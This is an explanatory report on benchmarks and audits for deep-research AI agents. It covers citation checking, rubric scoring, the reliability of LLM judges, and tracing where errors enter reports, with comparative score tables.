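Averages across several qualities can also hide weak citations. In *DEER*'s results, GPT-5.2 with web search had the highest average score of any system, at 6.62. Its score for information integrity, which covers whether claims are factual and whether citations support them, was 5.57, the second lowest among the eight systems that searched the web. High scores for format, structure and ethics raised its average. OpenAI's deep-research agent had a slightly lower average, 6.50, but the highest score for integrity, 6.97.

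Citation audits can't show whether a report leaves out opposing arguments. Narayanan Venkit and colleagues tested for this by giving the systems debate questions worded to favour one side and checking whether the answers included points both for and against. GPT-5's deep-research mode gave one-sided answers to 54.7% of these questions, and Bing Copilot's equivalent did so for 94.8%.

A report's choice of sources can also be narrow. In *ReportBench*, OpenAI's agent cited about 10 scholarly works per report, while the survey papers on which the questions were based cited 153 on average. Only 38.5% of the agent's references also appeared in the corresponding survey. Gemini's agent cited 32 works per report, and 14.5% of its references appeared in the survey. Li and colleagues don't expect an agent to find all 153, since many of them support the same points. But a faithfulness score doesn't measure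 whether an agent cited the ten most important works or ten minor ones.

### Paywalls, changed pages and mistaken judges

All these audits rely on software to read the cited pages, and it often can't. Narayanan Venkit and colleagues excluded about 15% of links because they returned errors, caused by paywalls or missing pages. Onweller and colleagues counted links to paywalled pages as broken. An agent that cites subscription journals would lose marks under the second method but not the first, though it might be citing better evidence than an agent that uses only free websites.

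Paywalls also make the remaining judgments less accurate. Rao and colleagues cite a 2026 test of software that looks for miscited academic papers. The software was nearly perfect when it could open the cited paper, but its accuracy fell to between 66% and 80% when the paper was behind a paywall.

A web page can change between the day an agent reads it and the day an auditor checks it. If Kestwick's transit authority replaces its early estimate of 7% with the revised 9% on the same page, an agent that correctly reported 7% will fail the audit. Stale links, whose pages have since gone offline, are an extreme case. Rao and colleagues tested links in reports that someone else had collected earlier, so some of the dead pages may have been online when the agent cited them. An auditor can avoid the problem by saving a copy of each page when the agent writes the report.

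Another gap is that Hirsch and colleagues checked citations only in running text, not in tables. This leaves out many of the figures in a typical report, including the kind of entry Evans found to be wrong in OpenAI's table of smartphone shares.

An LLM judge adds its own errors to an audit. Narayanan Venkit and colleagues used one for about 80,000 decisions on whether a source supported a statement. They had people repeat 100 of these decisions and found a correlation of 0.62 between the judge's answers and the people's, which they call moderate. Onweller and colleagues reviewed 50 to 100 of their judge's decisions to adjust it, but do not report how often it was right.

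Checking more claims makes the measured support rate more precise, but it doesn't remove the bias caused by a judge's errors. Suppose a judge wrongly rejects 15% of supported claims and wrongly accepts 15% of unsupported ones. If an agent's sources support 80% of its cited claims, the measured rate will be 0.80 × 0.85 + 0.20 × 0.15, or 71%. For an agent with a true rate of 60%, it will be 57%. Both scores are too low, and the difference between the agents has shrunk from 20 points to 14.

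Comparing the judge with human annotators helps only if the annotators are right, and the specialists working alone in the *DeepFact* experiment were often wrong. Some disagreements between judges and human annotators may therefore be the annotators' mistakes.

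## Checklist tests of whether a report answers the question asked

A report can pass a citation audit without answering the question. Researchers use rubrics to check for this, and on most of them the best agents of 2026 still miss a third to a half of what the criteria require.

### From a request to a score

*LIFESEARCH* (Wang, Jin and colleagues, 2026) describes a test from the Chinese technology company Tencent. Hired workers wrote requests about everyday life and office work, and experts turned them into 203 tasks with about 20 criteria each. In one task, someone who keeps track of course materials wants a profile of the public code repository LLMs-from-scratch as of 20 July 2026, covering its popularity, maintenance, licence, programming languages and learning resources.

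The experts wrote 26 criteria for this task. One requires the report to distinguish two numbers from GitHub, which hosts the repository. The field called "watchers" actually counts stars, a kind of bookmark, while a separate field counts people who subscribe to updates. Another requires all information to date from 20 July or earlier.

Each criterion has a weight w between 0 and 1, which the experts set according to its importance. An LLM judge reads the report and gives each criterion a verdict y, which is 1 for a pass and 0 for a fail. The score for the task is:

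s = Σ wᵢyᵢ / Σ wᵢ

DeepSeek-V4 Pro reported 103,146 watchers and 838 subscribers and explained the difference, so it passed the first criterion. It failed the second because it had read both numbers on 21 August. It passed 14 of the 26 criteria (54%) but scored only 41.55%, because the criteria it failed carried more weight. The score implies a total weight of 5.9 for the passed criteria and 8.3 for the failed ones.

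The agent had warned at the top of its report that the figures were a month too recent, and many users would find that acceptable. It also explained that GitHub's data service returns only current values. It would have needed an archived copy of the page to get the July figures.

### Criteria that a generic answer would fail

A rubric can detect generic answers only if its criteria are specific. *DeepResearch Bench II* (Li, Du and colleagues, 2026) compares two versions of a criterion about labor loss in small cities. Almost any essay on the subject would pass the first, "Gave reasons for labor loss". The better version requires the report to attribute the loss to a mismatch in the types of jobs available. For the bus question, the 3,000-word essay on free public transport would pass the criterion "discusses how fare cuts affect ridership" but fail "states that bus ridership in Kestwick rose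 9%".

Criteria that name the expected content also make judging more reliable. If a criterion is vague, a judge has to know the subject to notice that a reason is wrong, and may accept an invented one. About 40% of the criteria in *LIFESEARCH* specify a number, an event or a named document.

A low score doesn't prove that a report is generic, though. A report could fail the Kestwick criterion by leaving the figure out or by giving 18%, and these tests don't count the two separately. A large gap between presentation and content scores is a better sign of generic answers. In November 2025, the eight agents that Li, Du and colleagues tested passed 75% to 92% of the presentation criteria but only 23% to 40% of the information criteria. xAI's agent, Grok, had one of the highest presentation scores (91.4%) and passed a third of the information criteria.

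*DRBench Pro* (Huang, Yan and colleagues, 2026) measures more directly how broadly and how deeply a report covers its subject. It has 144 tasks built from networks of related topics on Wikipedia, with about 300 criteria per task. Breadth is coverage of the main directions of research, and depth is how far the report follows a chain of related facts. The overall score is the geometric mean, √(breadth × depth), which penalises imbalance. A report with 90% breadth and 30% depth, typical of a generic answer, would score 52% rather than the 60% an ordinary average would give. The best of 16 agents scored 57.04%. But Wikipedia's account of a topic isn't tailored to one user's question, so a deep report could still omit what that user wanted.

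### Scores relative to another AI's report

Du, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *DeepResearch Bench*, used a different kind of score. Experts wrote the 100 tasks, which span 22 fields, but a language model wrote the criteria and weights for each one. The criteria fall under four headings: comprehensiveness, depth, instruction-following and readability. The judge then scores the report alongside a reference report, which Google's deep-research agent wrote in April 2025. If T is the new report's score and R is the reference report's, the final score is:

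S = 100 × T / (T + R)

The researchers chose this method because judges tended to give every report a high score when they saw it alone. A score of 50 means the two reports are equally good, but it doesn't show how good they are. If the judge marks out of 10, two excellent reports with 9 each produce a score of 50, and so do two poor ones with 3 each. A perfect report would score 55.6 against a reference with 8, and 71.4 against a reference with 4. A system that scores 55 could therefore be close to perfect or only slightly better than a mediocre reference.

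Du and colleagues advise readers to look at rankings and proportional differences instead of absolute scores. More than 70 people with relevant expertise rated reports by four agents on the 50 Chinese tasks. According to *DeepResearch Bench*, their ratings agreed closely with the automatic scores. This supports using the test to compare agents, but it doesn't show that any of the reports would be good enough to use.

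The results by heading also suggest that an answer can do roughly what the user asked while offering little analysis. GPT-4.1 mini, a small OpenAI model with an ordinary search tool, scored 39.7 for instruction-following and 20.8 for depth. OpenAI's deep-research agent scored 49.3 and 45.3.

### Expert articles as the standard

*DeepResearch Bench II* replaced the AI-written reference with published work by human experts. The researchers chose 132 openly licensed articles, such as reviews of solid-state batteries and of the magnetic sense of birds, and derived a task from each. They also extracted 9,430 criteria. Each task has an average of 71, of which about 53 concern information, 13 analysis and 6 presentation.

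A language model drafted the criteria, and the researchers tested them on the source article. If the article met fewer than 90% of the criteria for information or analysis, the model had to write new ones. People then revised the criteria, and experts spent more than 400 hours reviewing them. The researchers told the agents not to open the source articles and removed credit where a report cited them, but they could not fully prevent access.

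OpenAI's agent, running on o3, had the highest score in November 2025, at 45.4%. Google's agent with Gemini 3 Pro followed at 44.6%. The best agent therefore met fewer than half of the requirements, whereas a score of 50 on the first test has no such direct meaning.

Li, Du and colleagues describe this as a substantial gap between agents and human experts, but the comparison favors the source article, which passes nearly all the criteria because they came from it. Another expert answering the same question might choose different evidence and fail many of them. *RubricAtlas* (2026) addresses this by collecting the requirements that recur across many expert reports of the same type. It also scores completeness separately from the validity of the argument, since a report can include every expected analysis and still contain bad reasoning.

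### Requests that had disappointed users

Perplexity built the tasks in its *DRACO* test (2026) from real requests to its deep-research product. The researchers sampled 1,000 difficult requests from September and October 2025, which they identified by signs of dissatisfaction such as a thumbs-down on the previous answer. A language model removed personal information from the requests and added detail, and the researchers then selected 100 tasks.

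Twenty-six experts, including doctors, lawyers and financial analysts, worked on the rubrics, which average 39.3 criteria per task: 20.5 for factual accuracy, 8.6 for breadth and depth of analysis, 5.6 for presentation and 4.8 for citations. If Perplexity's agent scored above 90% on a task, the experts had to revise it, which happened with about 45% of the tasks.

Of the 3,934 criteria, 415 describe faults and have negative weights. A typical penalty is 10 to 25 points, but the penalty is at least 50 for harmful medical advice and up to 500 for dangerous advice. The score is the sum of the weights of the criteria that the report meets, divided by the sum of the positive weights, with a minimum of zero. Suppose the positive criteria are worth 100 points and a report gets 70 of them. An unsupported claim with a penalty of 25 would reduce its score from 70% to 45%, and a dangerous medical recommendation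 would reduce it to zero, however good the rest of the report was. Under most other rubrics, such a recommendation would count as one failed item among dozens.

These are the scores of four systems in February 2026, as percentages:

| | Perplexity (running on Claude Opus 4.6) | Claude Opus 4.6 with search | Gemini | OpenAI (o3) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Overall** | 70.5 | 59.8 | 59.0 | 52.1 |
| **By axis** | | | | |
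| Factual accuracy | 67.9 | 57.9 | 54.9 | 51.4 |
| Breadth and depth | 66.0 | 57.3 | 59.9 | 51.4 |
| Presentation | 90.3 | 73.8 | 87.1 | 63.2 |
| Citations | 64.6 | 56.2 | 51.5 | 45.8 |
| **By domain** | | | | |
| Law | 90.2 | 88.6 | 83.5 | 66.7 |
| Academic | 82.8 | 72.0 | 72.7 | 73.5 |
| Medicine | 80.5 | 72.5 | 58.8 | 65.0 |
| Finance | 71.0 | 48.5 | 49.4 | 42.1 |
| General knowledge | 66.3 | 67.0 | 59.6 | 51.5 |
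| Shopping | 64.7 | 51.9 | 53.8 | 44.7 |
| Personal assistant | 63.8 | 55.2 | 61.9 | 49.4 |
| Technology | 63.1 | 53.2 | 56.8 | 46.3 |
| User-experience design | 62.4 | 54.3 | 50.8 | 51.9 |
| Hard-to-find facts | 58.1 | 66.2 | 62.8 | 54.5 |

All four systems did best on presentation, as in *DeepResearch Bench II*. Finance was the weakest domain for three of them, perhaps because its rubrics contain the most factual criteria, almost 28 per task.

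Perplexity designed the test, and its own product came first. The choice of tasks probably didn't favour that product, since the researchers preferred requests that had disappointed Perplexity's users and made tasks harder when its agent did well. The comparison between the first two columns is the most informative, because both systems use the same Claude model. Perplexity's software added 10.7 points on average, but the plain model scored 8 points higher on hard-to-find facts. The paper reports that Perplexity led in every domain, which is true only if the better of two versions of its product is counted in each domain.

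The scores and the size of that lead also depend on the judge, so a statement that an agent meets 70% of experts' requirements means little without the judge's name. The table uses verdicts from Gemini 3 Pro, which gave Perplexity an overall score of 70.5%. Replacing Gemini with GPT-5.2 lowered that score to 50.4% and Perplexity's lead over plain Claude to 7.7 points. Replacing Gemini with Claude Sonnet 4.5 raised the score to 75.5% but lowered the lead to 5.4 points. The top four systems stayed in the same order with all three judges.

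### Three recurring failures

In August 2026, Wang and colleagues ran 12 models on a more recent benchmark, *LIFESEARCH*, giving each the same search tools and instructions. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol came first with 63.4%, and Claude Opus 5 was second with 56.1%. The other ten, including Tencent's own Hy4 Preview and Hy3, scored below 50%. GPT-5.6 Sol's scores varied a lot between tasks, and it scored below 50% on 41 of the 203.

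The researchers describe three failures that kept recurring, though they do not report how often each occurred. Sometimes GPT-5.6 Sol and ByteDance's Doubao-Seed-2.1-Pro stopped to ask the user a question. The test had no user to answer, so the run ended without a report. The models had ignored an instruction never to ask for human help, but in a commercial product a question like this may be perfectly sensible. The low scores on these tasks don't show how good the report would have been after a reply. (Whether clarifying questions improve reports is a separate matter.)

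The second failure is using information from outside the requested period, as in the GitHub example. Hy4 Preview was especially prone to this. An agent searching the web will usually find current figures first, and these can be wrong for the date in the question. The instructions in this test described the date as a hard cutoff, so the models had no reason to treat it as a rough guide.

Omitting required details is the failure most relevant to generic answers. In one task, a team was choosing between two modes of Dify, a tool for building AI applications. Hy4 Preview correctly reported that one mode can start from either user input or an automatic trigger, but didn't mention that a single workflow can't use both. A team might not discover this until it had designed a workflow that needed both. The report passed 14 of its 18 criteria but scored 60.4%, because the four it failed carried about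 40% of the weight.

In another task, a research group wanted papers on growing winter wheat in ridges or raised beds. Hy4 Preview wrote a suitable search query that included "winter wheat", but then listed a paper with "spring wheat" in its title. The agent evidently applied the constraint when it wrote the query but not when it selected results. A reader skimming the report would probably miss the mistake, because the paper is real and almost on topic.

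### Requirements that the user never stated

An agent that lists spring wheat has ignored a stated constraint. Responsibility is less clear when a report omits something the user never mentioned. Some test designers therefore label each criterion as explicit or implicit.

One *LIFESEARCH* task is to compare admissions at two American universities, including the middle range of SAT scores and its midpoint. An explicit criterion requires official data wherever it exists, as the user requested. An implicit one requires the agent to calculate the midpoint by averaging the 25th and 75th percentiles, not use the median. The user didn't spell this out, but someone familiar with these statistics would know it, so it is reasonable to blame the agent for missing it.

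Other unstated needs are impossible to infer. Suppose the councillor with the bus question represents a town of 60,000 people and wants examples from places of similar size. If the question doesn't mention this, even an excellent researcher could return examples from three large cities, and a rubric that penalised an agent for doing the same would be measuring luck. If the councillor had mentioned the town's size and the agent still chose large cities, it would have failed to follow instructions.

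*DRACO* largely avoids this problem by adding the missing details before the test. One request began as a string of keywords comparing three expensive cameras, and in the final version the user is a professional photographer in New York who is changing equipment for commercial fashion work. Another began as a few phrases about industrial automation and became a four-part question about Saudi Arabia, with named companies, dates and preferred sources. *DRACO* acknowledges that this may make the tasks too specific. Its scores show how agents handle detailed requests, and vague ones might produce more generic answers. Perplexity found that its users got better results when they gave more context at the start, though people who write detailed requests may differ in other ways.

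*ResearchRubrics* (2025) tests both kinds of requirement, with about 100 prompts and more than 2,500 criteria written by experts. The leading agents of 2025, from Google and OpenAI, met less than 68% of the criteria on average. They failed mainly because they missed implicit context and reasoned poorly about the information they had found.

Adapting a report to a particular reader is harder to test. LiveResearchBench, another 2025 test, includes a target audience for the report. Li, Du and colleagues call this a very preliminary attempt, because a sentence or two about the audience doesn't establish what a reader already knows. For example, an undergraduate may not need every concept explained, and a professor may need some background. They suggest that agents would need a memory of the user to adapt reports well. Their own test doesn't measure this adaptation, as its presentation criteria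 mainly cover format and layout.

### Scores in September 2026

*LongCat-DeepResearch Technical Report* (2026), by a team at the Chinese delivery company Meituan, has the most recent comparison of the main commercial products. The team ran its own agent, LongCat, and the deep-research modes of ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini on three of these tests. ChatGPT used GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude used Opus 5, and Gemini used the smaller Gemini 3.7 Flash.

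| | ChatGPT | Claude | Gemini | LongCat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *DeepResearch Bench* (relative score) | 55.0 | 53.4 | 50.2 | 55.3 |
| *DeepResearch Bench II*, overall | 47.2 | 48.2 | 46.7 | 51.4 |
| – information | 42.0 | 44.4 | 41.8 | 46.4 |
| – analysis | 52.3 | 51.2 | 51.3 | 60.7 |
| – presentation | 87.0 | 81.0 | 84.8 | 83.1 |
| *ResearchRubrics*, overall | 74.2 | 72.9 | 64.9 | 79.8 |
| – explicit requirements | 83.6 | 79.6 | 76.4 | 87.0 |
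| – implicit requirements | 70.4 | 70.6 | 60.3 | 79.5 |

The main findings from 2025 still hold, although scores have improved. Reports are still much stronger on presentation than on information. Every agent meets a larger share of the explicit requirements than of the implicit ones, by 7 to 16 percentage points. But the three big companies' agents still missed 16% to 24% of the explicit requirements by weight, so improving the wording of a request can solve only part of the problem.

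With GPT-5.5 as the judge, OpenAI's 2025 agent scores 43.0% on *DeepResearch Bench II* and its 2026 agent scores 47.2%, a gain of about 4 points. An older judge gave the 2025 agent 45.4%, so comparing that score with the 2026 one makes the gain look smaller than 2 points. On *DeepResearch Bench*, also judged by GPT-5.5, OpenAI's agent rose from 47.8 to 55.0, while Google's rose only from 50.0 to 50.2, possibly because Google's earlier agent used the larger Pro version of its model.

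Meituan's own system, LongCat, had the highest overall score on all three tests, but there are reasons for caution. The team trained its model partly on research tasks whose rubrics follow principles similar to those of the tests, including implicit requirements. It left missing reports out of the averages, and the number of scored reports varied between systems. Claude's overall *ResearchRubrics* score came from an outside source, and the team could not check it. LongCat's 0.3-point lead over ChatGPT on the first test is too small to be meaningful.

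Mercor's *DeepResearch Bench II* leaderboard, which uses 130 of the tasks, has a higher top score, 56.1%. OpenAI and Anthropic have released new models since the September comparison, so the products in use at the end of 2026 may score higher than those in the table.

### How well the judges agree with experts

To choose a judge model, *LIFESEARCH* had two or three experts independently mark each of 20 reports, against 402 criteria in total. They initially disagreed on 65 criteria (16%) and settled these by discussion. The best judge, Gemini 3.1 Pro, matched the final labels 84.25% of the time, so it was wrong about as often as the experts had initially disagreed with one another.

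Taking a majority vote over three runs raised Gemini's accuracy by less than 0.1 points, because it gave the same verdict in all three on 98.8% of the criteria. Its errors were mostly systematic, so a small spread between repeated gradings, such as the one *DRACO* reports, is not evidence that the grades are correct. Nobody has shown that Gemini's mistakes are equally likely in both directions. If they were, GPT-5.6 Sol's 63.4% would correspond to a true score of about 70%, but if Gemini is lenient, the true score is lower.

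The judge in *DeepResearch Bench II*, Gemini 2.5 Pro, did better, matching people's labels on 91.75% of criteria, though that check used only ten reports. The more specific criteria may have been easier to judge.

Errors on single criteria partly cancel out when researchers rank whole systems. Wang and colleagues had people rank reports from seven models on 30 tasks, and their ranking closely matched the one from rubric scores, with a rank correlation of 0.89. The top four models were in the same order in both. The largest disagreement was over Tencent's Hy3, which came fifth by rubric score and last in the human ranking.

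### The advantage of longer reports

A rubric that gives credit for each required item favors longer reports, which have more chances to include those items. Most of the criteria in *LIFESEARCH* don't penalize irrelevant text. GPT-5.6 Sol's reports averaged 23,679 characters, nearly twice as many as Claude Opus 5's. Across the 12 models, report length and score had a rank correlation of 0.60.

Longer reports did not always score higher. Hy4 Preview scored 49.7% with reports of about 10,000 characters, while Gemini 3.6 Flash scored 34.7% with slightly longer ones. Scores were more closely related to the number of steps an agent took (a correlation of 0.76) than to report length. Longer reports may therefore score well partly because the agents that write them have done more research. In *DRACO*, OpenAI's o3 agent produced nearly three times as much output as Perplexity's agent running on Opus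 4.6 and scored 18 points lower.

Readers may prefer a shorter report that omits a few minor items. Meituan's team prioritizes evidence and coverage and acknowledges that LongCat's reports can be long, dense or repetitive as a result. On *DeepResearch Bench*, LongCat scored highest of the four systems compared for comprehensiveness, depth and instruction-following, but ChatGPT and Claude both scored higher for readability.

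## Tracing errors from the research plan to the final report

A rubric can show that the bus report omits Dunmarch, but not why. The agent may never have planned to look at Dunmarch, may have looked and found nothing, or may have found the ridership figure and dropped it while condensing its notes. To find the step at which an error entered a report, researchers study traces, which are logs of an agent's plan, searches, notes and drafts. But companies reveal only part of what their commercial agents do, so the most detailed studies cover open-source systems.

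### Why a report departs from its plan

An agent may write its plan before it searches the web. Hirsch and colleagues compared AI-Q, MS-Agent and TrajectoryKit, the three highest-ranked open-source systems on the *DeepResearch Bench* leaderboard in May 2026. NVIDIA's AI-Q has a separate planner that reads search results before writing an outline and a set of criteria for the report. MS-Agent's orchestrator writes the plan before any search, and TrajectoryKit also divides the question into subtasks before it searches.

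With the bus question, a planner that hasn't searched has to rely on what its model learned in training. It might assign researchers to three cities that cut fares years ago and leave out Kestwick. AI-Q's planner searches first, so it could have found a news story about Kestwick. Hirsch and colleagues still found mistakes in 22% of the sentences they sampled from AI-Q's plans, judged against the search results the planner had read. They didn't compare searching before planning with searching after it in the same system, so their results don't show how much the order matters.

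A plan may also stay the same when the research goes badly. Suppose Dunmarch publishes its ridership only in an interactive chart that the agent can't read. A human researcher would probably try the transit authority's annual report, but an agent may move on to the next item. Yu and colleagues list similar obstacles, including dead links, pages that block automated visitors, and video. In Meituan's LongCat system, the plan doesn't change once the research on each section has begun. Each researcher can search further within its own section but can't add sections to the plan.

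OPPO classified only 5.6% of failures as rigid planning, but in a finished report, the effects of a rigid plan can look like a simple lack of information.

Research that was planned and completed can still be lost when one agent passes it to another. In AI-Q, the orchestrator writes the report from its researchers' notes. MS-Agent adds another handover, because a reporter drafts the report one chapter at a time and the orchestrator then edits the draft.

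### Testing one sentence against an agent's inputs

An ordinary citation audit compares the final report with the web pages it cites, so it can't show which agent made a mistake. Hirsch and colleagues instead compare each agent's output with the input that agent received. A researcher agent that repeats a false summary from its input passes this test, because the error began earlier.

Suppose the orchestrator writes that ridership in Port Ellery rose 6%. An LLM judge, GPT-5 mini, tests the sentence in five steps:

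1. It extracts every passage in the orchestrator's inputs that supports the sentence. If the passages together don't fully support it, the sentence is a hallucination.
2. It works out which citations belong to each passage, since a citation may appear elsewhere in the paragraph.
3. It discards the passages that have no citation. If the rest no longer support the sentence, the error is uncited input reliance.
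4. It works out which citations belong to the orchestrator's own sentence. If there are none, the error is uncited output.
5. It keeps only the passages whose citations all appear with the sentence. If these don't support it, the error is insufficient citations. Otherwise, the sentence is correct.

AI-Q's traces contain examples of all four error types:

| Error type | Example |
|---|---|
| Hallucination | A researcher's note gave commands for a Google cloud service that were not in the documentation it cited. |
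| Uncited input reliance | The report explained how some trading models show which data they use, based on a note with no citation. |
| Uncited output | The report paraphrased Berkshire Hathaway's 1992 shareholder letter but left out the link in the researcher's note. |
| Insufficient citations | The report took figures on central banks' reserves from one World Bank document and cited only another. |

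Each sentence gets one label, and the judge stops at the first problem it finds. A sentence that goes beyond its inputs and also lacks a citation therefore counts only as a hallucination.

A hallucination in this sense can be true. In one case, the orchestrator wrote a sentence with points that were missing from its inputs, but the cited page discussed some of them. Hirsch and colleagues suggest that the model was already familiar with the subject. The sentence still counts as a hallucination because the orchestrator had no evidence for those points when it wrote them.

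### Which agents make the most mistakes

Hirsch and colleagues ran the three systems on 20 English questions from *DeepResearch Bench*. They sampled up to ten sentences per agent for each question and excluded sentences that needed no citation. These are the percentages with a mistake:

| Task | AI-Q | MS-Agent | TrajectoryKit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extracting passages from one page | 3.8 | 6.4 | – |
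| Summarising one page | – | 0.9 | 14.9 |
| Summarising several search results | 62.0 | – | – |
| Writing research notes (researcher) | 70.8 | 46.6 | 50.0 |
| Drafting chapters (reporter) | – | 61.6 | – |
| Producing the final report (orchestrator) | 30.9 | 16.8 | 92.5 |

The agents made few mistakes when they worked on one page at a time and many more when they combined several. Model quality could explain part of this difference. AI-Q's researcher ran on Nemotron Nano 30B, a small open model, and its orchestrator ran on the much stronger GPT-5.2. But the best result in the table, 0.9%, came from GPT-5 nano, the smallest model in MS-Agent. Combining sources therefore seems harder than summarising one, whatever the model.

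### Why the orchestrator accounts for most of the final errors

To find where an error began, Hirsch and colleagues start with a sentence in the report that needs a citation but has none that supports it. They test the orchestrator first and attribute the error to it if it made a mistake. Otherwise, they follow the supporting passages back to the agent that wrote them and test that agent in the same way. They stop when they find a mistake or reach an original web page.

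One trace led back to a search summary about the US Space Force. The summary described plans to share tracking data with NASA and allied countries, but none of the pages it summarised mentioned these plans. A researcher agent repeated part of this claim with links to real articles, and the orchestrator put it in the report. The researcher and the orchestrator both passed their own tests because each had accurately reported what it received.

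Such cases were rare in AI-Q's reports. Hirsch and colleagues attributed 200 errors to the orchestrator (84.7% of the total), 35 to researchers and apparently one to a search summary. This seems to conflict with the table, where the mistake rate of AI-Q's researcher is more than twice that of its orchestrator.

Both results can be true because they measure different things. The 70.8% is a share of the sentences in researchers' notes, many of which never reach the report. Each note also ends with raw extracts from the pages it cites. These extracts were the most reliable material in the system, so the orchestrator can sometimes write a correct sentence even when the rest of the note is wrong. The 84.7% is a share of the errors in finished reports, so it doesn't depend on how many sentences the orchestrator got right.

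The order of the tests also increases the orchestrator's share of the errors. Suppose a researcher invents a 16% rise in ridership for Port Ellery and links to the city's transit authority, and the orchestrator repeats the figure in the report. If the orchestrator keeps the link, it passes its test, and the trace continues to the researcher. If it drops the link, the trace stops at the orchestrator, and the researcher's invention goes unrecorded.

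AI-Q's other results are consistent with this explanation. About 41% of the sentences in its reports that needed a citation had none that supported them, and about 31% of the orchestrator's sampled sentences failed its own test. If these were mostly the same sentences, the orchestrator would account for about three-quarters of the errors before the trace reached any other agent. A perfect orchestrator therefore wouldn't remove 84.7% of the errors, because some of the sentences it now leaves uncited would turn out to depend on faulty notes.

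Most of the orchestrator's errors concerned citations, and only 30% were hallucinations. Nearly half (48%) were sentences with no citation, even though the notes they were based on had one. Hirsch and colleagues later tested two changes to AI-Q, one prompted by the high share of citation errors.

In MS-Agent, 52.6% of final errors were attributed to the orchestrator and 47.4% to the reporter. Here too, nearly all of the orchestrator's errors concerned citations. Some MS-Agent reports cited internal notes by codes such as "02e74b", which readers can't interpret. A claim cited this way is hard to check but not necessarily false.

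### Invented statistics with real links

Hallucinations made up 95% of the errors in TrajectoryKit's final reports, compared with about 31% for AI-Q and 11% for MS-Agent. When Hirsch and colleagues read the reports, they repeatedly found that TrajectoryKit's orchestrator had invented precise statistics and attributed them to real sources that didn't contain them.

Hirsch and colleagues attributed every final error in TrajectoryKit to the orchestrator. Half of the sentences sampled from its researcher agents also had mistakes, but the orchestrator failed so often that the trace would rarely have reached them. All of TrajectoryKit's agents ran on gpt-oss-20b, a small open model from OpenAI. Hirsch and colleagues suspect that the model explains why TrajectoryKit differed from the other two systems, since all three have broadly similar structures, but they didn't test TrajectoryKit with a stronger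 model.

A reader can often spot AI-Q's typical error, a missing link, without opening any sources. But TrajectoryKit's invented statistics come with a working link to a relevant source, so the reader has to open that source and check for the number.

### What the traces leave out

The results come from 20 questions and three open-source systems, and the commercial products may fail in other ways. The study also excludes tables. The method's labels matched human labels 76% of the time, and its judgments about which passages supported a sentence matched human judgments 75% of the time. Misidentifying the passages can cause the method to trace an error to the wrong agent.

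Tracing, like any check of a report's claims, also misses omissions, such as the dropped comparison with Dunmarch. Finding omissions requires starting from the user's request or the plan.

### Errors in the planning steps

In *Why Your Deep Research Agent Fails?*, first released in January 2026, Zhan, Fan and colleagues traced errors starting from the user's request. They studied agents from OpenAI, Google, Perplexity, xAI and Alibaba's Qwen team, and an open-source agent from Salesforce. They reconstructed the commercial agents' steps from what each product displayed on its web page. They then divided each question into separate requirements and each plan into separate actions.

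Software looked for three kinds of planning error. An agent might ignore a requirement, for example by searching for jobs when the user asked for full-time jobs. It might take a step that departs from the request. Or it might plan a step that looks sensible but depends on something it made up earlier.

| Agent | Requirements that no step addressed | Steps that departed from the request | Steps based on an earlier hallucination |
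|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 4.2% | 3.9% | 0.6% |
| Qwen | 10.5% | 1.9% | 1.8% |
| Perplexity | 18.4% | 3.1% | 0.2% |
| Gemini | 18.8% | 0.4% | 1.1% |
| Salesforce | 28.5% | 2.2% | 0.9% |

The table omits xAI's agent, Grok, because it did not display its planning. For four of the other five agents, ignoring a requirement was much more common than the other errors. Gemini's agent, for example, almost never planned an irrelevant step but planned no step for nearly a fifth of the requirements. A user reading its list of steps would find little to object to, because nearly all of them fit the request.

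These rates don't apply to ordinary use. The researchers chose 75 of the 100 questions because two other agents had hallucinated most on them, and altered the other 25 so they had no answer. The software counts a requirement as addressed if any planned step is relevant enough to it, even if the step finds nothing or the agent leaves its findings out of the report.

Zhan and colleagues also linked errors to the later errors that depended on them. For Gemini and OpenAI, more than 57% of the errors that led to others occurred in the first third of the research. The researchers take this as a sign that early unsupported claims make later steps more vulnerable to error. But part of the pattern would appear anyway, because an early error has more later steps to affect.

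The agents also used fewer of the passages they retrieved late in the research, even when these were more relevant to the question than earlier ones. If an agent works through its plan in order, this could leave the last items with the weakest evidence, though the study doesn't test that directly.

### Giving up too early or too late

When a planned search fails, an agent has to decide whether to keep trying, change its approach or stop. FutureSearch describes early versions of two products getting this wrong in opposite ways. It asked both agents for the original source of a claim, credited to the website CyberSeek, that the United States needed over 200,000 more cybersecurity workers. OpenAI's agent couldn't read the site's interactive map. It mentioned job-postings data from the company Lightcast, which was the correct answer, but stopped there and named the wrong source. Perplexity's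 agent kept going and, in this case, traced the claim to Lightcast.

Perplexity's agent ran essentially the same search six times for the question about UK excess deaths and never found the right figure. It identified other possible methods but didn't pursue them effectively. An instruction to be more persistent might have helped OpenAI's agent with the CyberSeek question, but it would only have wasted time here.

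Stopping too early can also turn a failed search into a false finding. *SciExplore* (2026) describes an agent that had to identify mutations in one gene associated with protein deposits in the brain. It made a reasonable search, saw no direct match on the first page of results and concluded that no such evidence existed. It could have tried synonyms or searched a catalogue of genetic studies for the condition first. In a report, "no evidence exists" looks like a research finding, and the reader can't tell that it is based on one search.

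Some agents in Zhan and colleagues' study gave up too readily. Half the questions, 50 in all, were short-answer questions, but 25 of these had been altered and had no answer. Salesforce's agent correctly rejected 80% of the unanswerable questions but got none of the answerable ones right. It reported finding no answer for 80% of all 50, so it apparently couldn't tell the two kinds apart. Gemini's agent had the opposite problem and correctly rejected none of the unanswerable questions. OpenAI's agent got 28% of each kind right.

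### An outline that changes with the evidence

One proposed solution is to let the plan change during the research. *WebWeaver* (Li, Guan and colleagues, 2025), which describes a system from Alibaba, criticises two common designs. An agent that writes its outline before searching depends on its model's knowledge, which may be out of date. An agent that searches first and then writes a fixed outline can cover only what its first, undirected searches found.

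WebWeaver's planner alternates between searching and revising the outline. If a search for the bus question turned up Varrow, which abolished fares, the planner could add a section on it and search for its ridership. The planner also stores evidence from each page and cites it in the outline. A separate writer then works through the outline one section at a time, retrieving only the evidence for that section. This reduces how often the system has to condense its findings.

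For each question, the planner, running on Claude Sonnet 4 in 2025, rewrote its outline about twice and saved about 112 pages. To test the effect of revision, the researchers took questions on which it had produced three versions of the outline and wrote a report from each version. On *DeepResearch Bench*, where 50 means equal to the reference report, comprehensiveness rose from 48.9 with the first outline to 50.8 with the third, and depth rose from 46.3 to 48.4. An LLM judge's score for the outlines rose by about 10 points out of 100. Much of the improvement in the outlines therefore apparently didn't carry over to the reports.

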